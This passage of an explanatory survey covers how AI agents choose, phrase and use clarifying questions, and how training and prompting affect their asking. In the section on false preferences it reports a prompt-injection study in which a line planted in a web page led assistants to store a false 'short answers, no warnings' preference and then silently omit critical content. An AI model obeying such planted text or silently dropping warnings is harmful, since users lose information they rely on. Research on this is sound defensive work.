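If the aim is to identify the condition, splitting the possibilities evenly is better because it always takes three questions, while asking about one condition at a time takes 4.4 on average. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, choosing questions by information gain helped a language model ask about more informative things.

But the symptom checker's task is to recommend what the patient should do. Suppose one of the eight conditions is an emergency and the other seven need only rest. Sending an emergency patient home does harm of 100, and sending a patient who needs only rest to hospital does harm of 10. If the system can't ask anything, it should send the patient to hospital, because the expected harm is 7/8 × 10 = 8.75, compared with 1/8 × 100 = 12.5 for sending her home.

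If the system asks the question that splits the conditions four and four, there is a 50% chance that the answer rules out the emergency and the patient can safely go home. Otherwise, the emergency is one of four remaining conditions, and the system should send the patient to hospital, with an expected harm of 3/4 × 10 = 7.5. Averaged over the two answers, the expected harm is 3.75. Asking directly about the emergency reduces the expected harm to zero.

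| Question | Information gain | Expected harm afterwards | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.75 | – |
| Splits the conditions four and four | 1 bit | 3.75 | 5 |
| Separates the emergency from the rest | 0.54 bits | 0 | 8.75 |

The question with about half the information gain is therefore worth nearly twice as much. This result depends on the other seven conditions all requiring the same advice. If each needed a different drug and the wrong drug did harm, a question that splits the conditions evenly would be more valuable.

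*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that information gain equals the value of information if asking carries no penalty and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct interpretation. An agent that maximizes information gain therefore acts as if its only goal were to be sure what the user means. This is reasonable when all mistakes are about equally serious, or when nobody can say how serious they are.

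Developers can take consequences into account without assigning numbers to them. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this with an operations research agent that keeps a list of gaps that could change the mathematical model it is building. For example, a company may say that demand is 1,000 units but not whether it may deliver some late. At each turn, the agent drafts three questions about gaps on its list and chooses one by a fixed order of priority. Questions about the company's objectives come first, then its rules and constraints, then which decisions the model should cover. Questions about mathematical details rank low.

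In a test with multiple-choice questions, this agent found all the important missing requirements in 67.5% of runs, compared with 50.6% for a simpler agent. But part of its advantage comes from asking more questions, ten per run versus 2.4 for the simpler agent.

### Tool parameters as a shared ontology

The formal definitions of a modern agent's tools give it a kind of ontology. A tool for creating sales reports might have the parameters "quarter", "region" and "returned orders", each with a list of permitted values. The agent can ask about any parameter that the user's request leaves open. However, the definition is a shared ontology only to the extent that the user understands it. A sales manager could choose a region but not a value for a parameter called "ledger_id".

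*Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur et al., 2026) uses tool definitions to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's predictions. Suppose a user asks an agent to text Maya, who has a work number and a home number. A model that always picks the default number looks certain. The paper's system, SAGE-Agent, instead considers the possible values of the phone number parameter and gives each number a probability of 0.5, because the user hasn't said which to use. If the user asks to call "Alex from work" and only one of two Alexes has a work number, the agent doesn't need to ask which Alex the user means.

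The agent lists the possible tool calls and multiplies the probabilities of their parameter values to get a probability π_i for each call i. A value that the user has specified counts as certain, and each of n open values gets a probability of 1/n. The agent then gives each possible question q a score:

$$
\text{score}(q) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\!\left[\max_i \pi_i(r)\right] - \max_i \pi_i}_{\text{expected value of perfect information}} - \lambda \sum_{a \in A(q)} n_a
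$$

Here r is the user's reply, π_i(r) is the probability of call i after that reply, A(q) is the set of parameters question q asks about, and n_a is how many times the agent has already asked about parameter a. The expected value of perfect information is the expected increase in the probability of the best call after an accurate reply. The last term penalizes repetition, with a weight λ that Suri and colleagues set to 0.5. The agent asks the question with the highest score, or proceeds without asking if that score is too low.

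Suppose the sales report could cover either of two quarters and any of three regions, and could include or exclude returned orders. Each of the twelve combinations has a probability of 1/12. Learning the region would raise the probability of the most likely combination to 1/4, so that question is worth 1/4 − 1/12 ≈ 0.17. Asking about the quarter is worth 1/6 − 1/12 ≈ 0.08, so the agent asks about the region first.

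The formula counts a call as either right or wrong, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do. If a report for the wrong quarter would mislead investors and one for the wrong region would only annoy a colleague, the agent should ask about the quarter first. The penalty for repetition can also be too strict. If the manager replies "the usual one" when the agent asks about the region, a second question about it scores 0.17 − 0.5, which is below zero, so the agent can't ask what she meant.

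Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on tasks such as editing documents, booking travel and controlling a vehicle, with simulated users and requests that lacked up to three details. The results with the model GPT-4o were:

| Agent | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Agent that chooses questions by how much they would reduce disagreement among sampled solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 |
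| Standard agent with the tools' definitions in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy over the standard agent came from including the tool definitions in the prompt. SAGE-Agent's scoring added four percentage points, which is small compared with how much the results varied between tasks. Its clearer advantage was asking roughly half as many questions. In a smaller test, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 cut questions by 18% to 27% and changed accuracy by less than 3%, so most of the repeated questions were probably unnecessary.

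SAGE-Agent also asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained every detail. That is fewer than the 2.1 to 2.9 the other agents asked, but the ideal number is close to zero. The method does not fully separate the user's intent from the model's predictions, because a language model still drafts the possible calls and interprets the replies. If that model fills in a detail the user never gave, the formula treats it as certain.

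### Open questions and options

The agent can ask "Which period should the report cover?" or offer the manager two periods to choose from. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) calls a question closed if it limits the user to a fixed, complete list of answers, and open otherwise. By this definition, adding "or something else" makes a question open, even though the user still sees a list.

Questions that offer options take less effort to answer. In a study by Kwon and colleagues, people preferred a robot's yes-or-no questions to open ones. Options can also make answers more accurate. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) studied systems that write a program from a user's examples. When several programs fit the examples, the system can ask the user to work out the correct output for a new input or to pick an answer from a list. People answered the multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately and slightly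 faster. Working out an output could mean finding every relevant object in a picture, and people often missed some.

A list also shows users their options. The manager may not have thought about returned orders until she sees "include" and "exclude". The list can also include the consequences of each option. *Is That Clear?*, an experiment on whether answering questions affects how well people notice planted errors, gave two options per question and described a benefit and a downside of each.

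The main drawback of a list is that it leaves out answers the agent hasn't thought of. In Ge and colleagues' test, an agent offered three options per question, and a simulated user could choose a fourth to answer in its own words. In 132 of 1,129 cases, or about one in nine, none of the three options fitted. When the researchers removed the fourth option and made the simulated user choose the closest answer, the agent found all the important requirements in 44.7% of runs, down from 50.6%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the agents in the two versions also asked different questions.

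A forced choice is worse than no answer if the agent treats it as certain. Suppose the manager wants the last three full months for a comparison with another company, and the agent offers her only the calendar and fiscal quarters. In mid-May, those months are February to April, which is also the last fiscal quarter, so she picks that and gets the right report. If she asks again in mid-June, she needs March to May, and neither option is right. If the agent has concluded from her earlier answer that she prefers fiscal quarters, it will send her February to April again.

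People who don't know the answer may also pick an option just to move on, and the agent can't then distinguish their guess from a preference. AILog avoids this by accepting "unknown" as an answer, and an agent could do the same by offering "I don't know" or "you decide" as replies.

Ge and colleagues also compared multiple-choice questions, with the fourth option, to fully open ones. All four language models asked fewer questions when they offered options. DeepSeek V4 Pro found all the important requirements slightly more often with options (50.6% of runs versus 47.2%), Opus 4.8 did equally well with both (58.3%), and the other two models did better with open questions.

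This test probably underrates open questions, because the simulated user answered only what the agent asked. A real manager who hears "What will you use the report for?" might say that it is for the board on Friday and should look like last quarter's. That answer could settle the format, the deadline and the level of detail. An open question therefore works well when the agent has little idea what the user wants. Offering options is better when the agent knows the likely answers and only has to find out which one is right.

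### When the vocabulary isn't shared

The user may understand a term differently from the system. Lopez and colleagues give the example of two people who ask AquaLog who collaborates with their institute. One means the people who work there, and the other means outside organizations that share projects with it. Similarly, a manager who recently came from a company whose fiscal year starts in April might answer "fiscal" and expect a report on January to March. Neither she nor the agent would notice the misunderstanding, because "fiscal" is a valid answer to "Calendar or fiscal?" Asking about "February to April" makes such a misunderstanding much less likely.

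In other cases, the user lacks a concept that the system needs. Lopez and colleagues also tried AquaLog with an ontology of wine and food. AquaLog couldn't answer "Which wines are recommended with cakes?" because the ontology links wines to courses of a meal, not directly to cakes. The user had to ask about wines for "dessert courses based on cakes", which few people would think of unless they knew how the ontology was organized.

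An agent can often avoid concepts the user doesn't know by asking about a specific case. To find out whether to sort sales by posting period, for example, it can ask the manager, "If a customer ordered on 30 April and we entered the order on 2 May, should it count as an April sale?" The case must be one where the possible readings lead to different answers. Asking about an order placed and entered on the same day wouldn't help, because it would fall in the same month under either reading.

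The user may want something that the system has no term for. One person in Lopez and colleagues' study asked AquaLog about the department's "top researchers". The ontology had no way to rank people, so no list of its existing relations could have included the right answer. A language model can interpret such a request and ask whether "top" refers to citations or seniority. But if its tools can't rank researchers by either measure, it should say so before asking, because the user's answer wouldn't help.

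## Using the answer and keeping what was learned

Suppose the sales manager answers her agent's question with "February to April. I always use fiscal quarters, and ours start on 1 February." The agent needs only the months to finish this report. It can also infer from her reply that she will probably want fiscal quarters next time, and it now knows the company's start date, which would help her colleagues too. If the agent doesn't keep this information, it will have to ask her again in August.

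### From the reply to a decision

Many replies are less clear than this one, and an agent that forces every reply into one of its options will record choices the user never made. "The one with March in it" fits both quarters. "Same as last time" depends on which earlier report she means, and a "yes" to "January to March, or February to April?" picks neither.

Bayes' rule describes how far a reply y should move the agent's belief:

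$$
b_y(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,p(y \mid \theta')}
$$

Here b(θ) is the probability, before the reply, that the user meant θ, and p(y | θ) is the probability that a user who meant θ would give reply y. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 for the fiscal quarter. The user would be equally likely to reply "the one with March in it" whichever quarter they meant, so the probability stays at 0.7.

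"I'm not sure" can be an informative answer, because someone who wants an exception usually knows it. As an invented example, suppose 70% of users want the usual fiscal report and 30% want calendar quarters for a special purpose. If 20% of the first group would say "I'm not sure" because they have never thought about it, but only 5% of the second group would, then that answer raises the probability that the user wants fiscal quarters from 0.70 to 0.14/0.155 ≈ 0.90.

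What the agent should do next depends on why the user doesn't know. Finin (1986), in *Interactive Classification*, notes that a user may be unable or unwilling to answer, may first need a definition or a paraphrase, or may only partly believe the answer she gives. Repeating the question to the manager in the same words won't help. If she didn't understand it, the agent can ask instead whether January's sales should count. If she doesn't have the information, it can ask who does. If she doesn't care, it should pick the most likely reading and say which one it picked.

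Suppose the agent asks the manager about the quarter, the region and returned orders in one message, and she replies "just the north". This partial answer narrows the twelve possible reports to four. The agent should record the region and keep the other two questions open, because her silence on them doesn't mean she agrees with what the agent would have assumed.

The agent should also compare the reply with what she has already said. If she originally mentioned comparing the results with a competitor's January–March figures, "February to April" is a surprising answer. She may have changed her mind or misread the question. The agent can point out the conflict and ask which is correct.

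Whether an unsurprising answer needs confirmation depends on the stakes. If the manager's answers are right 90% of the time, "February to April" raises the probability of the fiscal quarter from 0.7 to about 0.95. A perfectly reliable confirmation would then be worth about 0.45 for a report worth 10, and 4.5 for a report worth 100. If each question has a penalty of 1, the agent should confirm only before the more valuable report. When it confirms, it should reword the question, since a user who misread it once may misread it again. Asking "So I leave January out?" would reveal the mistake.

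### Three things an answer can add

The manager's reply contains three kinds of information, which the agent should keep for different lengths of time and use for different people.

| What she said | What it is | How long to keep it | Whose requests it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| "February to April" | A fact about this request | As long as she may want changes to the report | Hers, for this report only |
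| "I always use fiscal quarters" | A lasting preference | Until she corrects it or it expires | Hers |
| "Ours start on 1 February" | A fact about the world | Until the company changes its calendar | Everyone's at the company |

Storing the user's preference separately from the company's fiscal calendar prevents errors later. If the agent saved "wants February to April" as her preference, it would produce the wrong report in August. If it saves her preference for fiscal quarters and the start date of the company's fiscal year as two records, it can work out that she now wants May to July. If the company moves its fiscal year, correcting that date once updates the reports of everyone who uses fiscal quarters.

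*Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, gives a similar example. "I usually spend forty dollars" is a lasting fact about the user, while "Only sixty tonight" applies to a single purchase. The assistant keeps a profile of personal facts and a separate record of past tasks. It adds to the profile only when a decision model judges, with a score of at least 0.8, that the user has clearly stated a lasting personal fact or wants one saved. After a night with a sixty-dollar limit, the assistant still gives the user's usual budget as forty.

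This rule misses preferences that people never state. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an optional process that infers preferences, but only from consistent evidence across several sessions. A stated preference overrides an inferred one, and the current request overrides both. If the user rejects an inferred preference, the system can't automatically add it again.

*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) uses inferred preferences to fill in details the user has never specified. In one example, the user rents a compact car, and the system infers that they prefer "economical and simple options across domains". The system revises its inferences as new evidence arrives, and a verifier rejects any that are too specific or that conflict with the user's history. This inference could make a question about hotels unnecessary, but someone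 who rents a small car because it is easy to park may still want a good hotel. It would be safer for the system to list cheaper hotels first than to treat the inference as an answer the user has given.

### Learning the words of a community

When AquaLog, the university question-answering system, asks a user which relation a word refers to, its learning component saves the user's choice. Lopez and colleagues explain how it distinguishes the two meanings of "collaborates" in the question "Who collaborates with the knowledge media institute?"

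The user who means the institute's staff picks the relation "has-affiliation-to-unit". AquaLog stores the word "collaborates", the chosen relation, the name of the ontology, the user's details and the kinds of things on either side of the relation. Those kinds are at first "person" and this particular institute. AquaLog then moves up the ontology to the most general classes the relation allows, which are people and organizational units, so it can reuse the answer when somebody later asks who collaborates with the informatics department in Edinburgh.

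The user who means outside partners picks "works-in-the-same-project". AquaLog stores this meaning for pairs of organizations, so it doesn't overwrite the one for people. But "who" can refer to a person or an organization, so the wording of the next question may not show which meaning applies. The user's details help here, because someone who logs in gets their own meanings and can delete them, whereas an anonymous user gets everybody's, including some they probably don't want.

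Lopez and colleagues also planned to let groups share what their members had taught AquaLog. If many doctoral students used a word the same way, AquaLog would apply that meaning to all doctoral students. Their 2005 paper doesn't measure how many questions the learning component saves. That number must depend on how often the same expressions recur, and they probably recur often in a department where people talk every day.

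### Learning facts by asking

AquaLog learns new words for relations that its ontology already contains. *Learning Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering through Conversational Dialog* (Hixon, Clark and Hajishirzi, 2015) describes a system with no fixed ontology. The system talked with users about science questions, extracted concepts and the relations between them from what users said, and stored these in a knowledge graph, which it then used to answer questions. Its dialogues succeeded more often than those of a simpler system that only added search terms to the question.

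A system without a fixed ontology lets users introduce any concept, but it may store one thing under two names, such as "Obama" and "Barack Obama". Liu and Mazumder (2020), who give this example in *Lifelong Learning Dialogue Systems*, argue that chatbots should keep learning from their users after release, and they list matching such names among the unsolved problems.

*Lifelong and Interactive Learning of Factual Knowledge in Dialogues* (Mazumder, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes CILK, a system that asks for help when a user's question contains something missing from its stored facts. In the paper's example, the user asks which country Boston is in, and CILK has nothing stored about Boston or the relation "located in country". It asks for an example of the relation, and the user answers that London is in the UK. It then asks for a fact about Boston, and the user answers that Harvard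 University is there. From these answers and the facts it already has, CILK infers that Boston is in the USA.

CILK represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers, which it adjusts so that known facts score higher than made-up ones. The score for a possible fact, such as "Boston is located in the USA", is

$$
S(h,r,t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_h[i]\,v_r[i]\,v_t[i]
$$

where v_h, v_r and v_t are the lists for Boston, the relation and the USA, and N is their length. CILK tries every entity it knows in place of the USA and answers with the one that scores highest, unless that score is below a threshold. It keeps the facts the user supplied but not its own answer, which may be wrong.

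In the tests, a program played the user and always told the truth. The table shows how often CILK's first answer was correct on questions from two collections of facts, WordNet and Nell. Declining to answer counts as correct if CILK had no information about the entity that was the right answer.

| What the question contained | WordNet | Nell |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity and known relation | 34.7% | 27.6% |
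| Unknown entity | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Unknown relation | 15.9% | 10.7% |
| Unknown entity and unknown relation | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| All questions | 25.3% | 17.2% |

The user does a lot of work for little benefit. If both the entity and the relation are new, she may have to supply four facts and still have only about a one in twenty chance of a correct answer. CILK also tends to guess when it should decline. It declined only about a third of the time when it had no record of the right entity.

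The benefit goes mostly to later users because the system keeps the facts. CILK also asks about entities and relations it already knows if it has done badly on them. Without these questions, its overall accuracy fell from 25.3% to 23.5% on WordNet and from 17.2% to 15.8% on Nell. Asking for three facts about an entity instead of one raised accuracy from 22.1% to 25.3% on WordNet but hardly changed it on Nell.

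The same group built IKAI, described in *Continuous and Interactive Factual Knowledge Learning in Verification Dialogues* (2020), to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether Obama is a US citizen. IKAI looks for a chain of relations between the two entities in the question. If a link is missing, it asks the user how two entities in the chain are related. For example, the user might say that Honolulu is in Hawaii, which completes a chain from Obama's birthplace to the USA. If the user can't answer, IKAI guesses how closely the two entities are related from how similarly texts use their names.

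With no questions allowed, IKAI could process only half of the WordNet queries, because the others contained something it didn't know. One question per query raised this to 97%, and three raised it to 100%. These percentages don't measure whether its answers were correct. The simulated user could supply only 1% of the missing links and 11% of the links that connect a new entity to a known one. Its replies to these questions barely changed IKAI's F1 for true statements, which was 0.532 with them and 0.529 without them on a third collection, Freebase, and 0.612 either way on WordNet. In this test, IKAI therefore benefited more from being able to carry on after "I don't know" than from the few links it obtained.

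### Placing a new concept in an ontology

A new concept is more useful to a system that can relate it to its existing concepts. KuBIC, a program Finin describes, asks questions to find the right place for a new concept in its ontology, a tree in which each concept inherits the properties of the one above it.

Suppose a user wants to add "tandem bicycle" to an ontology of vehicles, and KuBIC has established that it belongs under "unmotorized wheeled vehicle". Two more specific concepts come below that one:

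| Concept | Wheels | Power | Cargo | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | Human | People | Direct or chain |
| Tricycle | 3 | Human | People | Direct |

The user has said that a tandem has two wheels, which rules out "tricycle" and leaves only "bicycle". KuBIC doesn't accept "bicycle" yet, because she may have left out a detail that rules it out, so it asks about the properties she hasn't confirmed. She confirms that a tandem carries people. When KuBIC asks whether the drive is direct or by chain, she narrows this to a chain. Every property now fits, so KuBIC places "tandem bicycle" below "bicycle".

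If several candidates had remained, KuBIC would have asked about the property sure to eliminate the most, whatever the answer. A designer can also specify which properties it asks about first. The order matters in a large ontology because users generally found 30 or more questions unacceptable in earlier research that Finin cites.

Finally, KuBIC checks whether any existing concepts belong below the new one. For example, somebody may add a general concept of laser printers, with a property for printing speed, to an ontology that already contains a specific laser printer. The existing printer moves below the new concept and inherits that property. Because one user's answer can change concepts that other people entered, KuBIC asks the user to confirm the move.

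This works when properties define a concept. Finin points out that many concepts lack a complete definition, and that such concepts may make up more than half of the ontology in real applications. An office might call some customers "strategic accounts" without any written criteria. Questions about size or revenue then can't prove that a customer belongs in the group, so the system has to ask directly. KuBIC also can't delete concepts or change their existing properties. Finin's paper describes the system's design but doesn't report a user trial.

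### False, conflicting, outdated and private answers

A false answer does more harm once the system stores it, because it affects later tasks. Liu and Mazumder propose keeping new facts in a separate store until K other users, chosen at random, have confirmed them. If each person has a 10% chance of confirming a false fact, and they answer independently, the chance that three people all confirm it is one in a thousand. But people share misconceptions. If half the sales team wrongly believes that the fiscal year starts in January, the chance that three of them all confirm it is one in eight. For facts like this, checking the finance handbook is better than asking more users.

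A false preference can come from a source other than the user. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested AI assistants on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health and money. In one test, the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained a line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro then always saved the false preference that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. Of their later answers, 93% and 84% respectively left out something critical, nearly always without telling the user. An assistant that followed *Jarvis*'s rule and saved only what the speaker says about themselves should ignore such a line, if it correctly tracks where each statement came from.

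Genuine preferences can cause similar harm if the assistant applies them to situations the user didn't have in mind. When users in the same study had really asked for brevity, 78% to 96% of the omissions were still silent. Adding a one-line instruction reduced silent gaps to 2% to 8% of answers, but most of the missing content stayed missing. Having the assistant list the essential points before it looked at the user's profile restored more of the content in four of the five models. An agent should therefore record what a preference applies to, for example "short answers for sales updates", and never use it to remove a warning.

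When two users give conflicting answers, the agent's response should depend on whether both can be right. If two managers prefer different quarters, the agent only has to store each preference under the right name. But if they disagree about when the company's fiscal year starts, they can't both be right, so the agent should keep both statements, note who made them, and ask the finance department. Liu and Mazumder add that after correcting a fact, a system must also correct everything it inferred from it. The agent can do this only if it has recorded which conclusions depend on which answers.

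Preferences also go out of date. *Jarvis* gives each saved fact a period of validity and a link to any record it replaces, and only an explicit correction can replace a fact. In the Qwen system, a check prevents a delayed background update from overwriting a newer correction. The model must still recognize which statement is current. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes PersonaMem, a benchmark that tests this with long conversations in which the few relevant remarks are scattered among unrelated topics. An agent can help by mentioning a stored preference when it uses it, as in "February to April, because you said in May that you always use fiscal quarters". The manager can then correct the preference without having to remember that it was stored.

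*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains models on people's judgements of how an assistant should use its memory, notes that updating and deleting memories may also change what users expect later, but its experiments don't cover these long-term effects. A manager who deletes a preference will presumably also expect the agent to stop acting on anything it inferred from that preference.

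Private facts need the strictest limits on who can benefit from them. Liu and Mazumder warn that a system which learns its users' habits, situations and emotions puts their privacy at risk, and call for constraints on what it may share. Their safeguard against false answers, asking other users to confirm them, can violate such constraints. If the manager tells the agent that the northern office will close in June, asking three colleagues to confirm it would reveal the closure. The agent should ask others to confirm only facts they are already allowed to know. It should use any other fact only with the user who provided it, and delete the fact when the current report is finished if it matters only for that report.

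## Training and prompting models to ask

The nine models that Li and colleagues tested on browser tasks seldom asked questions, although the simulated users often left out details. One likely reason is that language models are usually trained with rewards for answering immediately. Developers can counteract this by prompting models to ask questions or by changing what they reward in training.

### Why training favours an immediate answer

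Developers train language models partly on people's preferences. A rater reads a conversation and ranks several possible replies, and training makes the model more likely to write replies like the top-ranked one. Suppose a rater wants a report on a fiscal quarter that runs from February to April. One reply is a finished report on those months, and the other is the question "January to March, or February to April?" She would probably rank the report higher, because it already gives her what she wants and the question only delays it. She never sees the conversation in which the same question keeps another manager, who wants January to March, from getting the wrong report.

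Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why models tend to assume one reading of an ambiguous request. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, attribute the problem to an earlier stage of training, when models learn to predict the next word, so that an agent that needs a city for its weather tool tends to fill one in when the user hasn't named one. Both explanations are plausible, but neither paper isolates the cause.

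To address this, Zhang and colleagues judge a reply by the conversation it leads to. Several simulated users send the same request with different meanings in mind. If the model asks a question, each user answers it, and the model replies again. The score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.

Suppose seven of ten managers who ask for "the quarterly sales report" want the fiscal quarter. Providing the fiscal-quarter report right away then scores 0.7, while asking a question that leads to the right report for all ten scores 1, so training favours the question. If all ten want the fiscal quarter, both replies score 1. Zhang and colleagues break these ties in favour of the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

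The tests used short factual questions from Google searches and three small language models. The F1 score measured how well the models' answers matched those that different users expected. Models that answered directly scored 21% to 25%. Models that always asked first scored 28% to 31% when trained with a standard reward model, which predicts raters' preferences for single replies, and 33% to 37% when trained with the new scores. The standard ratings were evidently worse at picking out useful questions. This doesn't show that the standard ratings favour answers over questions, because the models trained with either kind of score always asked first.

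Teaching a model when to ask was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so for 56% of the requests and reached an F1 of 24.3%, compared with 23.4% for asking equally often at random. Its choices matched human judgements of which requests were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Always asking also raised Llama 2's F1 on unambiguous requests, from 25.4% to 38.3%. The simulated users knew the right answer, so their replies may have contained hints that a real user couldn't give.

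Later work trains models over more than one exchange. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after each possible reply and rewards the reply for its effect on later turns. *UserRL* (2025) trains agents with simulated users through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from numerical rewards.

### Asking when needed

Prompting takes fewer resources than retraining. Wang and colleagues developed a prompt called Ask-when-Needed for agents that use tools. Before each tool call, the agent compares the user's instruction with the tool's documentation. If a required detail is missing or seems wrong, the agent asks the user and waits for the information before making the call. If none of its tools can do the job, it tells the user.

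To find out what goes wrong in practice, the researchers had ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 real tools. Of the problematic instructions, 56% lacked key information, 17% contained errors, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do and 11% contained ambiguous references. The researchers then built the NoisyToolBench benchmark by introducing these four problems into 200 clear instructions. The table shows how the prompt changed the results of a GPT-4o agent.

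| Problem with the instruction | Asked the right question | Made the right tool calls | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Several possible referents | 18% → 80% | 28% → 46% | 16% → 30% |
| Errors | 12% → 60% | 12% → 44% | 10% → 32% |
| Beyond the tools' abilities | 10% → 92% (told the user) | – | – |

The agent's questions improved much more than its final answers. When information was missing, it asked the right question 38 percentage points more often but gave the right final answer only two points more often. If the 200 instructions are split equally among the four problems, that two-point gain is one more correct answer. An agent that learns the right city can still call the weather tool incorrectly or misread the result.

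OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it replies, never asked the right question without the prompt, but with it did so for 78% of the instructions that lacked information. A prompt of a few sentences is unlikely to have taught the model to recognize missing information, so it probably could already do this but didn't tend to ask. That fits the idea that training discourages questions.

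NoisyToolBench contains only problematic instructions, so its main measure can't penalize an agent that asks every time. Its count of irrelevant and repeated questions gives some indication of whether an agent asks too much. GPT-4o asked between 0.5 and 0.7 of these per task on the first three kinds of problem. In a setup that explored many possible courses of action, Gemini 1.5 asked more than nine per task when an instruction could refer to several things. Wang and colleagues report that the prompt didn't affect performance on a separate set of 200 clear instructions.

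### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

A reward for asking must distinguish useful questions from useless ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* does this by measuring how much an exchange raises the probability a model assigns to what the user really wants. The paper uses a version of τ-Bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated retail and airline customers. A separate small model, the clarifier, reads the conversation after each of the agent's tool calls and decides whether to ask the customer a question.

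In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card, but hasn't mentioned the card. The reward is calculated as follows:

1. The clarifier's model computes how probable the full text of the customer's true goal is, given the conversation so far. The average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) is −3.26.
2. The clarifier writes several possible questions, and a simulated customer answers each one.
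3. The model computes the probability of the true goal again, with the question and answer added. After a question about the payment method, the average is −2.62.
4. The reward is the difference, which is 0.65. Each token of the goal has become about 1.9 times as probable, on average.
5. Training makes the questions with above-average rewards more likely.

If x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer, and g₁ to g_L the tokens of the true goal, the reward is

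$$
R = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(g_j \mid x,Q,A,g_{<j}) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(g_j \mid x,g_{<j})
$$

where g_{<j} stands for the tokens before g_j. Another possible question asked the customer to confirm that she still wanted the grey sneakers. She said yes, which added nothing, and the average fell slightly to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking nothing leaves the belief unchanged and earns zero, so silence beats a useless question. But the reward includes no penalty for the customer's time, so a question that helps only a little still beats silence.

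Calculating this reward requires knowing the user's true goal, which developers know in a simulation but seldom with real users. An agent could calculate information gain before asking, without knowing that goal.

The paper also tested a reward that uses only the belief after the exchange, without subtracting the belief before it. Average success was 12.8%, compared with 17.8% for the full reward. The paper's formulas don't explain this difference, because training compares questions about the same conversation, and subtracting the same number from all their rewards doesn't change which ones are above average. Either the two versions differed in some other way, or training runs vary enough to produce a five-point gap by chance.

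A later paper, *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), adds a choice between asking the user and checking another source. Training rewards questions that make the user's goal more probable and checks that make the correct next action more probable. An agent trained this way has less reason to ask a customer for something it can verify elsewhere.

### Whether the gain is large enough to matter

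The trained clarifier raised the average success rate across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points that the paper's abstract reports as a 3.7% improvement. The agents asked an average of 1.2 questions per task but saved almost one step elsewhere, so the average number of steps per task rose by only 0.3, from 24.6 to 24.9.

The average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 retail tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 2.6 points, or roughly four more completed tasks out of 165. All five agents improved on both the retail and the airline tasks, but they worked on the same tasks, so the ten improvements aren't independent of one another.

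Even with the higher figure of 3.7 points, the clarifier asked about 32 questions for each additional task completed. If a completed task is worth U and each question carries a penalty of c, the clarifier is worth using only when U exceeds about 32c. With a penalty of 1 per question, it would be worth using for a sales report worth 100 but not for one worth 10.

The gain was small partly because the agents failed at most tasks for reasons other than vague requests. One agent, based on Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of tasks with the vague requests and only 18.0% when the customer explained everything at the start. With the trained clarifier it reached 17.8%, so the questions recovered nearly all of that difference. An agent that can do the work once it understands the request should benefit more.

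For the agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2, the main benefit of training the clarifier was fewer questions for the customer. The trained clarifier raised the agent's success from 33.3% to 39.7%. A larger, untrained clarifier raised it about as much, to 39.6%, but asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

### Asking for a better view

Models that interpret pictures sometimes need the user to help, for example by moving an object that blocks the view. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 such models on seven sets of images, including unfinished sketches, blurred photographs and objects hidden behind blocks. The model could name the object, say that it didn't know, or request help, such as asking the user to move the blocks. A useful request produced a clearer picture.

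With the objects in full view, the models identified 98.3% of them on average. When blocks covered the objects and the models had to ask for a better view, accuracy fell to 8.2%. This set was the most extreme of the seven. Across all seven, accuracy averaged 79.8% with clear pictures and was more than 60 points lower when the models had to ask. De Min and colleagues had removed pictures that the models could often identify without help, so these figures describe cases in which asking was nearly always necessary.

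Some models asked fairly often, but without much understanding. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with meaningless ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. Of the six models they examined closely, the three that had asked most often kept choosing requests, and one chose them more often than before, in 49% of cases instead of 37%. The other three, which had seldom asked, cut their requests by 60% to 90%. A model that asks often may therefore simply be avoiding the answer "I don't know".

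Hints in the prompt helped less than Ask-when-Needed had helped tool-using agents. They raised average accuracy from about 17.5% to 25.8%, but in 16% of cases the models kept asking for help until they ran out of turns. Missing details are probably easier to recognize in an instruction than in a picture, because a tool's documentation lists the details an agent needs.

### Balancing the rewards

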